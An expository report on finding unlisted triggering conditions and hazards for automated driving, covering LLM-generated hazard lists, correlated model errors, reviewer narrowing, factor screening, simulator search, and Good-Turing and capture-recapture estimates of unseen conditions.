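These cases do not show what percentage of hazards the designers missed, because nobody counted the hazards that the same designers foresaw and prevented. Accident records leave out those hazards, along with any condition that has not yet caused an accident. Before 2008, for example, they left out the kind of ice involved in the flight 38 accident.

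## Language models as generators of hazards and triggering conditions

CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year. A large language model can list several hundred candidate hazards in minutes, and its training text covers far more accidents than any analyst has read about. It could therefore find some of the hazards that a human team misses, provided it doesn't miss the same ones.

### From a system description to a test

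Asking a chatbot to "list hazards" produces text that is hard to check. A German research institute proposes splitting the job into phases in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, with an engineer correcting the results of each phase before the next one begins. For emergency braking, a pipeline of this kind might work as follows:

1. An engineer describes the braking system and its operating domain. The model derives requirements from the description, and the engineer corrects them.
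2. The software asks the model for hazards or triggering conditions, one category at a time. The model might suggest "spray from a lorry hides the car ahead".
3. The engineer removes duplicates, such as "water thrown up by a truck obscures the lead vehicle".
4. Experts discard whatever is wrong or irrelevant and rate the remaining risks.
5. A model or an engineer turns the surviving conditions into scenarios that a simulator can run.

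Software can make the second step more systematic. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool for STPA, the method that examines a system's commands. For every command, the tool creates one slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This design, which they call completeness by construction, stops the model from skipping a question. But the model also wrote the list of commands, in free text, and any command it omitted gets no slots.

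Duplicates are hard to remove when they are worded differently. Tetteh and colleagues' tool matches items from different models by the words they share. In their comparison, its match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those of a method that matches by meaning. A tool that removes duplicates by shared words could therefore keep many paraphrases and overcount distinct hazards.

For the last step, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses a simulator and counts any scenario whose run violates a safety constraint as a triggering condition.

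Other pipelines start from accidents. *Txt2Sce* (2025) began with 387 California reports of collisions involving automated vehicles, removed the rear-end collisions, and gave a model the remaining 180. These yielded 33 basic scenarios, which the software varied and recombined. Removing rear-end collisions would be a poor choice for studying needless braking, whose most obvious consequence is being hit from behind. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) used both text and sketches from 100 crashes in an American database.

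Some tools divide the work among several *agents*, which are copies of a model with separate tasks. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) combines agents with document retrieval, so the model draws on relevant passages as well as its training.

### Comparisons with experts

The first studies tested whether a chatbot could do hazard analysis at all. Diemert and Weber found in 2023 that 64% of a model's hazard-analysis responses contained useful information, according to Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026). In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues tried STPA with ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand management. They thought ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but that a carefully designed process could outperform human experts. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*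 (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues automated as much of an automotive hazard analysis as they could and still found expert review crucial.

Later studies measured more, and their results depended heavily on the measure. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of an industrial plant's pipes and instruments and had each model produce a complete HAZOP worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a scenario can apparently resemble an expert's without making sense.

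*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 hazard analyses held out from a set of 3,000 from the car industry. Every case involved the same malfunction, unintended acceleration, in a different situation. The models had to describe how this could hurt someone and rate the risk. With worked examples in the prompt, they scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but only about 0.2 for connecting the danger to the particular situation.

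In one case, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's output had it accelerating on a straight road and hitting the vehicle ahead. The printed description of the situation includes the 33 metres but not the slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it wasn't given. But a team would want an analyst to think of a slope even if the description didn't mention one.

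The models were worse at rating risk. A few simple rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at assigning the overall risk level. Of the cases that engineers thought needed special safety requirements, the models rated 14.9% as needing none. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised that share to 41.0%. Newer, stronger models may do better.

A benchmark like SAFARI measures how much of the experts' work a model reproduces, so it can't show what the model adds. A model that names a real danger the engineers overlooked may lose marks because its answer disagrees with the reference. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that judged 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss and identified links that the expert annotators of the STPA handbook had omitted. These links connected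 items that were already listed and added no new hazards.

The best comparison comes from computer security. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, asked 40 people to look for weaknesses in identical copies of a computer network. They paired the participants by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to work with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Where the weakness was found | Distinct findings |
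|---|---|
| **Only in the group with a model** | 58 |
| **Only in the group without** | 16 |
| **In both groups** | 46 |

Of the 120 findings, the group without a model missed 48% and the group with a model missed 13%. Both percentages are probably too low, because the total leaves out anything that all 40 people missed. Comparable evidence for driving is scarce. The 2025 survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* found few studies that used human experts as a baseline.

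### Faster, more thorough or more original

Models write hazard lists faster than people do, and Lee and colleagues' cheapest worksheet cost about one cent. The whole analysis is not necessarily faster, because experts still have to find the valid scenarios among the rest, and the price excludes their work. Siddique reports that some vendors promise 60 to 80% less certification effort, but neither the price of a worksheet nor the speed of writing it can support that figure.

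There is also reasonable evidence, mainly from Yu and colleagues' experiment, that a model can find things a particular team missed. The fault-tree experiments make this plausible too, because many people did not notice that ordinary causes such as the ignition were missing from the tree, and a model that keeps listing ordinary causes could help with that. It might well have reminded Uber's engineers that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks.

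None of this shows that models generate conditions nobody has thought of. A model asked today about aircraft fuel systems may well list ice that builds up and then comes loose, but the accident report on flight 38 has been public since 2010, so the answer could come from its training text. The answer would still be useful to an engineer in another industry who had never heard of the accident. To test for originality, researchers could train a model only on text written before an accident and see whether it lists the cause. They would also have to count the other causes it lists, since a list of ten thousand will sometimes include the right one by luck.

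Models may be capable of this, but agreement with experts is the wrong evidence for it.

### Using several models as independent analysts

Combining hazard lists from several language models helps less when the models miss the same hazards. Suppose three models each miss 40% of a system's hazards. If their misses are independent, the merged list misses only 6.4%. But if the three share a blind spot that contains 30% of the hazards, the merged list misses at least 30%.

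Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from tasks other than generating hazards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

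Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people answering independently can also pick the same tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share mistakes. These explanations matter less to a safety team, because a tempting mistake shared by several models still defeats the purpose of asking more than one.

Statisticians can express the loss of independence as an *effective* number of votes. If every pair among *n* votes has the same correlation ρ, the votes are worth about

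n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured a correlation between errors of 0.68 when the same model answers repeatedly, 0.52 for different models in one family, and 0.47 across families, mostly on mathematics problems. At 0.47, nine models are worth 1.9 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrived at a similar result directly. Nine models from seven families, judging the relation between pairs of sentences, carried about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes' worth of information, and the panel did hardly better than its best member.

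A team looking for hazards can merge the models' lists and keep everything that survives checking, instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time. A merged list is valuable only if someone can tell which entries are right. Voting is still the worse choice for hazards, because it discards anything that only one model listed, and an unusual condition is likely to appear on only one list.

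Language models can also miss hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five older models readings in which several sensors were high at once but each stayed below its own limit. All five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning, though they were nearly perfect when a single sensor exceeded its limit. A hazard analyst would want to know about the combination, although one could argue that readings within limits don't call for a warning. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested three models that accept images on requests that were dangerous only in combination with a picture. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged the combination safe, it could correctly answer a question about the relevant detail.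 So the models often recognised the parts but missed the danger of combining them, as the designers of the DC-10 had.

It is less clear how similar models' ideas are when a question has no fixed answer, such as "what could go wrong?" *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes in the same words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Between 20 and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so models may still be more alike than the shared request explains, but the critique does not settle this. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied,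 which a team can try with little effort.

### What repeated generation can discover

If a language model's list of hazards has gaps, a team can keep asking it for more. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies this process mathematically, using a model in which a generator proposes candidates and a verifier accepts or rejects them. The system stores the accepted candidates and retrains the generator on them. A hazard pipeline need not retrain its generator, but adding accepted hazards to the next prompt could have a similar effect.

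They prove that the loop will eventually find every valid item in a finite set if four conditions hold. Applied to triggering conditions, these are:

- The system never loses a genuine condition it has accepted.
- For each undiscovered condition, the chances of generating it, added up over all rounds, grow without limit.
- The verifier has at least some fixed chance of accepting each genuine condition when it comes up.
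- The verifier never accepts a false one.

A verifier can easily fail the requirement to accept genuine conditions. If its simulator cannot represent smoke, a test of "smoke hides the car ahead" will show no problem, and the verifier will reject the condition however often the model proposes it.

Retraining can undermine the requirement that a model be able to generate the relevant hazards. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proposing smoke in the first round, and the chance halves every round because retraining favours hazards the model has already found. The chances over all rounds add up to 2%, so the model will probably never propose smoke, although it could have done so at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in, and prove that pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round prevents it.

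Repetition cannot uncover a condition that the generator has no chance of producing. If retraining never widens the range of possible outputs, every discovery lies within the original range. This is nearly true by definition, but the limit is weaker than it sounds because a language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues note that the practical question is what comes up within a feasible number of attempts. An expert's suggestion can widen the generator's range.

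Each new discovery also tends to take more attempts than the last. If the *k*-th most likely condition comes up with a probability proportional to 1/*k*^α, with α above 1, then finding *D* different conditions takes a number of attempts proportional to *D*^α, as long as a steady share of the output is valid and accepted. With α = 2, finding twice as many conditions takes four times as many attempts. A run full of repeats is a sign that this generator will produce little that is new, but it does not measure how many genuine conditions remain undiscovered.

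Meanwhile, false entries become a bigger problem. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of genuine conditions and 5% of false ones, and half of all candidates are false:

| Per 1,000 candidates | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **New genuine conditions** | 200 | 10 |
| **Genuine conditions accepted** | 160 | 8 |
| **False conditions accepted** | 25 | 25 |
| **False share of new entries** | 14% | 76% |

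The verifier is as accurate late in the search as at the start, but fewer real conditions remain to be found, so a larger share of the conditions it accepts are false. To keep that share constant, it would have to accept false conditions at about one-twentieth the rate.

Avestimehr and colleagues analysed an idealised loop, not a hazard analysis, so their theorems do not establish whether today's models can discover unlisted conditions. The theorems show why generating more text is a poor substitute for better checking. Software can check a mathematical proof almost perfectly, but checking that a condition could matter on a real road usually requires an expert or a test track.

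### The effect on reviewers

Those experts have a lot of output to review. Gemini wrote the most scenarios in Lee and colleagues' study, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the best validity rate of 37%, about 21 of those would be invalid. Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and reviewing 183 at five minutes each would take about 15 hours. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4.

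Reviewers who spend time correcting the model's list have less time to look for hazards it lacks. Siddique argues that the list also narrows what reviewers think of, because they adopt its categories and begin to doubt hazards of their own that the model didn't mention. Managers who have watched the model finish in minutes then shorten the schedule. In Siddique's theory these effects multiply, so three effects that each preserve 80% of a reviewer's ability to find new hazards would together leave about half. Siddique guesses, without measurements, that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the model's output.

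Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns of the same problem in nuclear regulation, where a reviewer may assume that nothing is wrong because a tool flagged nothing. In the fault-tree experiments, people reacted in much the same way to a printed diagram. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were not doing safety reviews, so direct measurements of safety reviewers would be more convincing.

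In Yu and colleagues' study, people who used the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network. This is the narrowing that Siddique predicts, and it may be why they missed 16 weaknesses that the other group found. But they also found 104 weaknesses to the other group's 62, so the model helped them find far more weaknesses than any narrowing made them miss.

A team can get most of the benefit and avoid much of the narrowing by changing the order of work. In one of Siddique's arrangements, the analysts finish their own list before seeing the model's output, then ask the model what they missed. In another, the model and the analysts work separately and a lead analyst merges the results. With separate lists, the team also learns which hazards only the model found and which only the analysts found. Neither arrangement saves the time spent on the first human analysis, which is the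 saving managers are most likely to want.

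## Finding unlisted conditions in driving data and simulation

Experts and language models must identify a condition before they can list it. A car that drives through smoke records the effects even if nobody anticipated smoke. Those effects are hard to notice among everything else that varies on the road.

### More variation than chance allows

The earlier comparison of failures in two cities could show that a list was insufficient. A team can make the same comparison between individual drives that match in every listed attribute.

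Suppose two car models each make eight drives on a dry motorway in daylight and meet 500 other vehicles per drive. Their sensors miss the following numbers of vehicles:

| Drive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car A** | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
| **Car B** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 32 |

Both cars miss 0.8% of vehicles, or four per drive on average. The counts would vary a little even if the chance of a miss never changed, so the team needs to know how much variation to expect. A common measure is

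D = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / x̄,

where xᵢ is the count for one drive and x̄ is the average. When misses are rare and independent, D should be close to the number of drives minus one, which is 7 here. For car A it is exactly 7. For car B it is 45, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. Something was probably different about drives 4 and 7, and engineers who watch the video from them might see smoke.

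Car A missed seven times as many vehicles on drive 2 as on drive 6 by chance, but anyone who compared only those two drives might look for a hidden cause. False alarms also become more common when a team tests many combinations of listed values. With 1,000 combinations and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look suspicious even if no condition is missing from the list.

A high D can have other explanations too. The misses may not be independent, for example if car B spent ten minutes beside one lorry that its sensors couldn't detect and the software counted the lorry 14 times. Or the list may include the right attribute but divide it too coarsely, so that drizzle and steady rain both count as "light rain". A low D is only weak evidence that no condition is missing, because smoke that was absent from all eight drives, or equally thick on all of them, would not make the counts differ.

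### Factor screening at BMW

Engineers can also propose possible causes and test them by experiment. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They call the method *factor screening*. For each measure of performance, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle, it has five steps:

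1. Experts list factors that might matter, and the operating domain supplies a range for each. The six-layer model of the road can prompt them, much as guide words do in a HAZOP.
2. The team decides which combinations of factors to test, leaving out impossible ones such as rain in a tunnel.
3. Drivers run the tests on a track with dummy targets and record the raw sensor data.
4. The team feeds the recordings through the software and calculates its performance. It can repeat this step for every new software version without driving again.
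5. Statisticians and experts select the factors with a clear influence. If in doubt, they keep a factor or run more tests.

Werling and colleagues use invented data to show that the choice of combinations can change which factors seem to matter. In their example, a vehicle sticks out into the car's lane, and a team tests whether detection distance depends on how far it sticks out, its angle, the car's speed or rain. The team first sets all four factors low and raises one at a time. After 100 runs, the angle seems to make no difference. The team then tries all 16 combinations of high and low, in 96 runs, and finds that the angle does matter.

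The formula behind the data explains why:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

Each x is −1 for low and +1 for high. The angle is x₂ and the speed is x₃. The two terms containing the angle add up to −2x₂(1 + x₃), which is zero at low speed. The team had first changed the angle only at low speed, so repeating those tests wouldn't have revealed the angle's effect.

With many more factors, testing every combination is impractical. Werling and colleagues therefore rely on *sparsity of effects*, the principle that a few factors and simple interactions account for most of what happens. Engineers can then test a small, well-chosen fraction of the combinations, as they do with pairwise coverage.

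The assumption is reasonable for average performance but riskier for rare failures, which may need several conditions at once. Suppose detection distance drops by 80 metres only when six factors are all high. A formula like the one above spreads this drop evenly over 64 terms, each with a coefficient of just 1.25 metres, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Even with perfect data, a model that kept only single factors and pairs would predict a drop of 27.5 metres when all six are high. Testing only high and low values can also miss problems at intermediate values, such as the damp road in Koopman's example.

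No choice of combinations helps with a factor that nobody proposed. If the factor varies during the tests, its effect is counted as random noise. In another of Werling and colleagues' illustrations, the chosen factors explain about 48% of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the model treats the rest as random. Some of the rest could come from an unlisted condition, or all of it could be ordinary sensor noise, and there is no way to tell from the percentage alone. A condition that never occurs during the tests, such as smoke from a fire beside the track, doesn't even add to the noise. Werling and colleagues accept that developers may overlook hazardous scenarios, which is one reason BMW monitors its customers' cars.

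### Adding traffic density to a causal model

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) use real driving data to look for conditions that experts left out. They start from the seven-variable model of laser sensors described earlier, which is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The experts drew the arrows, and the team calculated the probabilities from 80% of its recordings.

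The team then used the other 20% to look for surprises. For example, missing a fully visible car in good weather is surprising if the network gives that miss a low probability. The method counts an outcome as surprising if it is among roughly the least probable 5%, and flags a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes are surprising. On average it flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine by eye.

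The experts reviewed the scenes flagged for missed vehicles. They could name a possible new condition in 33 scenes but not in 29. Their suggestions included traffic density, vehicle size and cars loaded on a trailer. They also found mistakes in the labels marking where the vehicles really were. The team added three of the suggestions to the network, one at a time, and counted the flagged scenes again. A useful addition should make the outcomes less surprising, so fewer scenes should be flagged.

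| New condition | Effect it might explain | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic density** | Missed vehicles | −25% | Accepted |
| **Traffic density** | Vehicles hidden behind others | −50% | Accepted |
| **Traffic density** | Reflections | +8% | Rejected |
| **Motorway or city** | Missed vehicles | −4% | Inconclusive |
| **Parked, stopped or moving** | Missed vehicles | +29% | Rejected |

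The comparison of motorway and city was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from the city. (Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the dataset as about 20,000 instances.)

The rejected conditions are some evidence that the test works, since adding a variable did not automatically reduce the number of surprises. A stronger check would have been to shuffle the traffic density values at random before adding them and see whether the number still fell.

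Adee and colleagues admit that a third, missing variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. For example, dense traffic produces more exhaust gas, which was not in the network. If exhaust gas caused the misses, a rule about traffic density would still help on the roads where the team collected its data, but it would work less well in a city full of electric cars, where traffic can be dense without much exhaust. They also acknowledge that some flagged scenes may be due to chance.

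Someone working through a taxonomy would probably have considered traffic density too. The cars on a trailer are a better example of what recordings can contribute, because they are easy to forget when writing a list. But the dataset had no label for them, so the team could not test whether they mattered unless people first went back through the recordings and marked every loaded trailer.

### Grouping a model's errors

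Software can do some of the work of reviewing failures. It searches a perception model's errors on a set of labelled images for groups with something in common, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Researchers call such a group an *error slice*.

Some methods group errors by how similarly the model represents the images. This doesn't require a list of conditions, but a person still has to work out what the images in each group share. Other methods produce groups that already have names. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first recognise named concepts in an image, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then base their answer on those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong. Its explanations are easy to read and closely tied to how the model reached its answer, but they can't include smoke unless smoke is one of the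 named concepts.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name conditions that might cause errors, based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, and the software keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

The team compared methods by checking the ten objects that each method ranked highest for each known error slice. With the team's method, 73% of these objects belonged to the slice, against 63% for the best earlier method. The language model's general knowledge alone achieved 62% and image descriptions alone 21%, so most of the method's success came from what the model already knew, though the descriptions also helped. The results were also useful for repairing a detector. Retraining it with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person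 raised its accuracy score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

The method found 90% of the error slices in the benchmark when judged by a looser test of meaning. But three experts had defined those slices, and the team replaced every other error with the correct answer so that those errors wouldn't affect the scores. A method could therefore score 100% without finding anything new to the experts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss conditions that are rare in the images, and that the list of suggestions may be incomplete.

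### Searching a simulator for collisions

Because real recordings contain few dangerous moments, many teams create their own in a simulator. An engineer describes a scenario with adjustable numbers, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and the gap it leaves. A search program runs the scenario, measures how close the simulated vehicle came to a collision, and changes the numbers to make the next run more dangerous.

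*SimFusion* (2026) speeds up the search by combining a detailed but slow simulator with a faster, cruder one. It was tried on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in one cut-in and one emergency-braking scenario.

| Simulator | Failure coverage in the two scenarios |
|---|---|
| **Both combined** | 94% and 100% |
| **Detailed only** | 60% and 83% |
| **Crude only** | 23% and 0% |

The combination also found failures up to three times as fast as the detailed simulator alone. However, even 100% coverage includes only failures that can occur in the simulator.

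The number of failures a search finds can also exaggerate how much it has discovered. *Dynasto* (2026) points out that many failures are minor variations of one another, such as two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions. It removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events.

A search can also vary the vehicle's perception errors. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, uses a tool that adds realistic errors to the signals inside its driving system and looks for those that lead to a collision. Smith reports in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that the tool revealed within minutes that the system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that this would have taken tens of thousands of miles to happen on the road. An error in measured speed can represent many causes, including ones nobody has listed. Engineers still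 have to decide which signals to disturb and which errors are realistic.

### A driving test for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a test that outsiders could apply to any automated car without knowing how it works. One half resembles a driving exam, with a fixed set of situations at several levels of difficulty. The other half is meant to uncover unknown dangers by letting the car drive through simulated traffic.

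The simulated drivers behave like real ones, including their mistakes. Each has a small chance of failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these chances until the traffic had about as many crashes as real traffic in Michigan, roughly three per million miles. Waiting for a dangerous moment would take too long at that rate, so the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause trouble, makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and then corrects for this in the results. If a dangerous cut-in normally has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the software raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method is called *importance sampling*, and it gives an unbiased crash rate for the simulated traffic.

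In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of the exam. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of cases where someone crossed elsewhere, the situation in which Elaine Herzberg died. In simulated traffic it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the same set-up, so the results may not reflect Autoware as it was in October 2026.

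The simulated traffic also exposed three problems in Autoware. At a small roundabout, it planned a new path around a vehicle that had edged into its way, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed set of scenarios could miss it. The developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also failed to give way early enough to aggressive drivers when it had priority. Third, it stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. This limitation was new to the testers, but the developers had already listed it in Autoware's manual.

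All three problems concern how Autoware reacts to other vehicles, which is what the simulator varied. Liu and colleagues simplified the tests by bypassing Autoware's perception and giving it the true position of every object, so smoke could not have caused a failure however long the test ran.

The simulator matches Michigan's crash rate, but it may still lack important causes of crashes. The real figure presumably includes some crashes caused by ice or animals. The simulator has neither, so the adjustment makes up for those crashes with extra human mistakes.

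### What simulators leave out and recordings can miss

A search program can vary only what a simulator's builders modelled, so more computing power doesn't add the causes they left out. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose which features of a scenario to vary, without drawing directly on crash records.

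*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and found that no automated method covered everything likely to matter on real roads. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light. The reviewers thought simulator limitations might be partly responsible. They could name these items from their own knowledge, so the review doesn't show how many less familiar ones were also missing.

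Road recordings can contain things that nobody planned to study, such as the cars on a trailer. A sensible way to combine recordings with simulation is to find a new condition in the recordings, add it to the simulator, and vary it thousands of times. This only works if the company keeps the raw sensor data, or at least the data around failures and near misses, and not just a log of the listed attributes.

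Even raw data can leave out a failure. To count missed vehicles, somebody has to label where the vehicles were, often from the same recordings. If smoke hides a car from both the sensors and the labeller, the data will not show a miss.

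## Estimating how much remains unseen

A company that keeps its recordings can review every *intervention*, meaning every time a safety driver had to take over from the automated car. Suppose it has 500 of them, and its engineers have identified the condition that caused each one. Low sun caused dozens, while a loose mattress on the road caused one. The team can't inspect conditions it hasn't met yet, but it can count how often the recorded ones repeat. If nearly every intervention has a cause that recurs in the records, the team has probably met most of the conditions on its roads.

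### The chance that the next condition is new

Say that 25 of the conditions caused one intervention each, 10 caused two each, and the rest caused more. The team wants to know the *missing mass*, the total probability of all conditions that have not yet appeared. The standard estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ Φ₁ / n,

where Φ₁ is the number of conditions that occurred exactly once and n is the number of records. Here it is 25/500, so the next intervention has about a 5% chance of involving a condition that isn't in the records.

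Removing one intervention at a time shows why this works. If the removed intervention's condition occurred only once in the 500, it won't appear among the other 499, so that intervention would have come as a surprise. Repeating this for each of the 500 gives 25 surprises.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) give a short derivation in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. A condition with probability p occurs exactly once in n records with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the condition is absent from n − 1 records and then appears in the next one. Summing this over all conditions gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 records. The estimate doesn't require knowing what the unseen conditions are or how many there are.

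The 5% is a chance per intervention, not per mile. If the car needs an intervention every 10,000 miles, a new condition will cause one about every 200,000 miles. The estimate covers conditions that are new to the records, but some of these may already be on the company's list, since a company can list snow without ever having driven in it. To estimate the share of interventions caused by unlisted conditions, the team can freeze its list, collect new interventions, and count how many have a cause that isn't on it.

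A related formula lets the team test its estimate. The Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new conditions will appear if the team collects a further fraction t of the original number of records:

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For another 50 interventions, t is 0.1 and the formula gives about 2.4 new conditions. If ten turn up instead, something has probably changed, such as the roads or the software. The formula becomes unstable if the team uses it to predict beyond a doubling of its data.

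### The number of missing conditions

The missing mass doesn't show how many conditions are missing. For that, the statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound that also uses Φ₂, the number of conditions that occurred twice:

unseen conditions ≥ Φ₁² / (2Φ₂).

In the example this is 625/20, or about 31. To see where it comes from, suppose all the rare conditions are equally common and each occurs λ times on average in 500 interventions. The numbers of conditions that occur never, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 25 conditions seen once and 10 seen twice, λ is 0.8, so 25/0.8, or about 31, never occurred. If some conditions are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen ones can only be higher. The bound can still come out too high by chance, because it depends on small counts.

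Chao's estimate can also be far too low. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, work through an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Its answers have six meanings, of which three occur once and two occur twice. They assume that another 21 meanings are possible, each with a probability of 1%. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20%, close to the assumed 21%, but Chao's formula gives 2.25 unseen meanings when there are 21.

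For the car, a missing mass of 5% might consist of 31 conditions that each cause 1 intervention in about 600, or of 3,100 conditions that each cause 1 in 62,000. In the first case, the team could realistically find and fix most of the conditions.

### Two teams with the same blind spots

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. This *capture–recapture* method also works for lists of hazards. Suppose one team finds 40 triggering conditions and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If it also found half of all the conditions that exist, the total is 60. The two teams together found 50, which leaves 10 that neither found.

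The calculation assumes that a condition one team found is no easier for the other team to find than any other condition. Suppose there are 40 more conditions that neither team could have thought of, because both learned from the same accident reports. The true total is then 100, and 50 of those conditions are on neither team's list. But the lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 60.

Milder similarities also distort the result. In the table below, two teams each find 40 out of 100 conditions. The last two rows show the pairs of teams from the earlier comparison of merged hazard lists.

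| Conditions in common | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | True number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 (independent teams)** | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| **20** | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| **36** | 44 | 0 | 56 |

The teams in the last row would conclude that they had found everything, although they had missed more than half. Two language models with correlated errors would produce the same kind of underestimate. The estimated total will be too high if one team concentrates on the sensors and the other on the planning software, because they will find few of the same conditions.

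### How accurate the estimates can be

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the Good–Turing estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.62/n for large samples. With 500 interventions, the root-mean-square error could therefore be as large as 3.5 percentage points. For any estimator, the worst-case squared error is at least about 0.25/n, which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.2 points here.

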